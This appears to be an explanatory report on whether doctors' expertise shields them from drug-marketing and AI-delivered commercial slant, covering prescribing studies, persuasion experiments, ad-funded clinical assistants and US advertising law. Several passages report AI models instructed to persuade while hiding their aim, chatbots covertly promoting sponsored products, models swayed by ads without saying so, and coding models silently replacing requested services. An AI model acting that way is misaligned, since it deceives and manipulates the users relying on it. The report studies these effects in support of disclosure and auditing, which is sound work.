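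A later study, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, measured payments before prescriptions. Among 102,590 similar physicians, those who received payments in 2016 had about 58 more insulin claims each in 2017 than those who did not. But their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than the other physicians' since 2016, so nearly all of the gap already existed that year. Earlier payments could explain the gap, as could companies choosing to pay physicians who already prescribed more insulin.

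*Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* argues that the direction of causation hardly matters, because gifts to doctors who already prescribe expensive drugs still help keep them prescribing those drugs. That is plausible, but these doctors might have continued without the gifts.

Hospital rules offer better evidence, because they apply to every doctor, not just those a company picks out. The review *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* includes a study of opioid prescribing at American academic medical centres. Total prescribing fell by 8.8% where centres restricted gifts, fees and sales visits and also required disclosure. A disclosure requirement was linked to a 2.5% fall overall and a 6.3% fall for the brand-name opioids that companies were actively marketing.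 The centres may also have been trying to cut opioid use in other ways at the time.

Marketing probably does influence doctors, though nobody can say by how much. Drug companies spend more than $35 billion a year on it, often directly on health professionals, according to *Promoting Drugs to Doctors* (Shaw, 2026), and they would be unlikely to do that if it had no effect. If so, knowing the sponsor doesn't fully protect doctors, since a doctor at a company lunch usually knows who paid for it.

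None of these studies compares doctors with laypeople, who can't prescribe. Some research comes closer by testing whether physicians overtreat fellow doctors less than other patients. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as mixed. One study found less overtreatment among patients who were physicians, while others found that medical knowledge in the patient or the family made only a limited difference.

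### Why doctors think it happens to other doctors

*Of principles and pens* (2001) surveyed 105 trainee doctors at one American hospital programme about drug marketing. While 61% said it didn't influence their own prescribing, only 16% thought other physicians were equally unaffected. If most doctors were as immune as they claimed, most should have been able to say the same of their colleagues. The trainees' principles didn't predict their behaviour either, as all 13 who thought it wrong to accept conference lunches had accepted them.

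The survey is small and old, but later research supports it. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* found the same belief in all 15 of the studies it reviewed. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically* describes doctors who went to a drug company's all-expenses-paid symposium. Their prescribing of two of the company's drugs tripled, but they insisted the trip had made no difference.

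A rule that required companies to disclose their interests only when experts asked would therefore work badly, because the doctors most confident of their immunity would be the least likely to ask. Eric Campbell, a conflict-of-interest researcher whom Shaw interviewed, thinks that small gifts can influence doctors more than large ones because doctors are less wary of them. If he is right, doctors might resist a brief advertisement in a useful free tool less than they would a paid trip.

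### What helps against a persuasive AI

AI systems are already strong persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), ordinary people recruited online as persuaders shifted attitudes by 4.7 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. The experiment varied the persuaders' skill. Evidence on how the expertise of the people being persuaded affects the results is harder to find.

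Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested which kind of notice helps. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with an AI about one of 60 policies, knowing that a campaign for the policy was behind the chat. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it aimed to persuade. With no notice, participants' support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, the rise was almost the same, at 13.1 points.

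The label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would take and the order to hide its goal. That group's support rose by only 6.3 points.

Full disclosure removed only half of the influence. The notice was unusually frank, because few real sponsors would reveal that they had ordered concealment. A vaguer statement such as "this assistant has commercial partners" might reduce the influence much less. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of disclosure could wear off with repetition.

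Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a commercial slant by having 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random as "sponsored", so these were no better on average than the others, and a random choice would be sponsored 20% of the time.

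The last column of the table shows how well participants could name the promoted books. A score of 100% would mean that everyone noticed the steering and named only sponsored books.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Score for naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
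| Chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding the promotion made it harder to notice but less effective, though it still led nearly twice as many buyers to sponsored books as the ordinary search did.

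A "Sponsored" label only identifies a product, whereas the British participants who resisted best had read how the chatbot would behave. Salvi and colleagues suspect that their participants saw the labels but didn't apply them to the chatbot's arguments. The difference between a label and a description of the chatbot's behavior probably explains the different results, but this is uncertain because the two experiments involved different choices. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning also helped protect participants when they received it before a language model tried to change their views.

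Professionals are rare in this research. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) studied whether AI training affects people's response to persuasion. Of its participants, 0.36% were AI engineers and 0.36% were AI researchers, probably one person in each group. Salvi and colleagues leave the effect of AI literacy to future work.

Results from laypeople still allow some inferences about experts. Medical training doesn't teach a doctor what instructions a company has given its AI, so she is no better placed than the British participants to find out. But she knows more about the choice itself. In the book experiment, the techniques most closely linked to successful persuasion were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. If an AI promoted one of three blood thinners, a cardiologist could fill in what it left out about the other two, but nobody could do this for thousands of books.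 The experiment therefore probably overstates how much an AI could sway her within her field. Outside it, she would be more like the readers in the experiment.

### A slant that reaches doctors through their patients

Chen, Li and colleagues ran one of the few large experiments in which AI advice affected the decisions of practising professionals. At a large public hospital in China, they randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments, in a trial covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached cautions to most mentions of medicines, including 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without a caveat 94.5% of the time.

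Doctors then prescribed something in a smaller share of visits by patients with access to the chatbot, down 4.6 percentage points from 87%. They ordered tests in a larger share, up 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effects on those who did were several times larger.

No advertiser was involved in the slant, which Chen, Li and colleagues attribute to developers' fear of lawsuits. A developer can get into trouble for recommending a medicine but is unlikely to for recommending a test. This isn't quite manipulation, because OpenAI's published guidelines list protecting the company from legal harm as an aim, but the patients saw only medical advice. The slant may even have been good for them, because doctors often overuse some of the medicines concerned.

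The doctors didn't filter out the slant, although they had the training to do so. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views, and were largely absent among those who emphasised their own authority. Listening to patients is normally a virtue in a doctor, but here it also let the developer's priorities influence consultations.

### Who pays for the doctor's assistant

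OpenEvidence is free to doctors because drug and device companies advertise on it. The Miami Herald's *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, explains that doctors see the advertisements while they wait about five seconds for an answer. The company says 5% of questions have advertisements, which would be about 1.5 million a month, based on the 30 million monthly questions it reported in the story.

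In about 60% of searches, a doctor describes a patient and asks what to do, according to an internist whose account Boing Boing relays. An advertisement can therefore reach the doctor while she is choosing a drug, which a sales representative at lunch rarely can. But the advertisement lasts seconds and comes with no personal relationship.

An advertisement that a user can see and recognise is open persuasion. It would become manipulation if it changed the AI's answer without the user's knowledge. OpenEvidence promises to keep its advertising separate from its answers.

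A November 2026 study gives a reason to want proof of such separation. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 AI models 33 clinical cases, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases the share rose from 0% to 100%. In a sample of free-text answers, fewer than a third mentioned the advertisement.

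The advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations of poor drugs. Often the models switched between appropriate treatments, so a doctor would struggle to notice. If she asked 20 such questions, on average about seven answers would favour the advertised drug without the advertisement and nine or ten with it, a difference that chance often produces. Across 10,000 questions, the totals would be 3,500 and 4,760, a difference a researcher would almost certainly notice.

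The Mount Sinai team put the advertisement into the text that the model read, so its result doesn't show that OpenEvidence's answers are slanted. The team also didn't test whether doctors' prescriptions changed. It recommends that developers compare their systems' answers with and without promotional content. A doctor can't run that test on a commercial product, but the company or an outside auditor could.

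Programmers, like doctors, might get slanted output from AI. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review, cites a study of seven AI models that write code. The models systematically favored certain providers' services and sometimes silently replaced the service the user had asked for. A programmer's expertise can help her spot the replacement, but only if she reads the code. The review found no proof of systematic commercial steering in consumer health tools, though it had only two studies to draw on.

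### What US law requires of drug advertisements

US law doesn't treat doctors' expertise as a reason to tell them less in drug advertisements. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the FDA had no specific rules for television drug advertisements when they first appeared in the early 1980s, but it soon held them to the requirements it already had for advertisements aimed at physicians, which included full disclosure.

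Federal law requires a drug advertisement to summarise the drug's side effects, the reasons not to use it and its effectiveness, even when the advertisement appears inside an AI assistant. Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026) notes that competitors can also sue over misleading advertising, and that promotional activities may fall under the Anti-Kickback Statute, a criminal law against paying for business that federal health programmes fund. Prosecutors could plausibly use that statute if a drug maker paid for favourable answers.

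These laws fit advertisements and payments better than they fit an answer that favours a sponsor's drug but that no one paid for. The models in the Mount Sinai study changed their recommendations without being told to. RAPS (2026), an organisation for regulatory specialists, quotes a former FDA official who says that no agency guideline covers AI in drug promotion. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct to Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* describes the FDA's current campaign against deceptive drug advertising, which concentrates on advertisements to consumers.

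### The case for dropping interest disclosure for experts

The best argument for dropping interest disclosure is that an expert can judge a claim by its evidence, which is equally good whoever paid for it. If a sound trial finds that a new blood thinner causes fewer bleeds, a cardiologist should take notice even if the maker's advertisement led her to it. Knowing about the sponsor might make her dismiss the trial, and her patients would suffer. In the British experiment, disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 policies, so it seems to have made people more resistant to its arguments in general, not just the weak ones.

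In *Physician Perspectives on Pharmaceutical Promotion*, Mooney, Austad and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 2011 as medical students and trainees, and again in 2024. Shaw reports that many of them believed they could get useful information from marketing, although they also thought it damaged trust in medicine. A doctor who sees drug advertisements in a free product can guess who pays for it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intention to persuade was already obvious.

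The argument that experts are harder to manipulate works when the evidence clearly favours one drug and the prescriber knows that evidence well. It is much weaker when two drugs are about equally good, because the evidence leaves the choice open and a sponsor can decide it. Disclosure also does the least harm then, since a prescriber who distrusts the sponsored drug and chooses the other leaves her patient no worse off. Knowing that drug companies fund the assistant doesn't help her much either, because she may not know whether the maker of the recommended drug is one of them.

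Disclosure to experts can be useful even when the experts ignore it. DeJong and colleagues could study the meals only because the US government had begun to publish drug companies' payments to doctors. The doctors already knew about their own lunches, but the researchers needed public records to compare the prescriptions of those who accepted them with other doctors' prescriptions. Published figures on how often an AI assistant recommends its advertisers' drugs could be just as useful, because a hospital pharmacist or a researcher could examine them even though most doctors never would.
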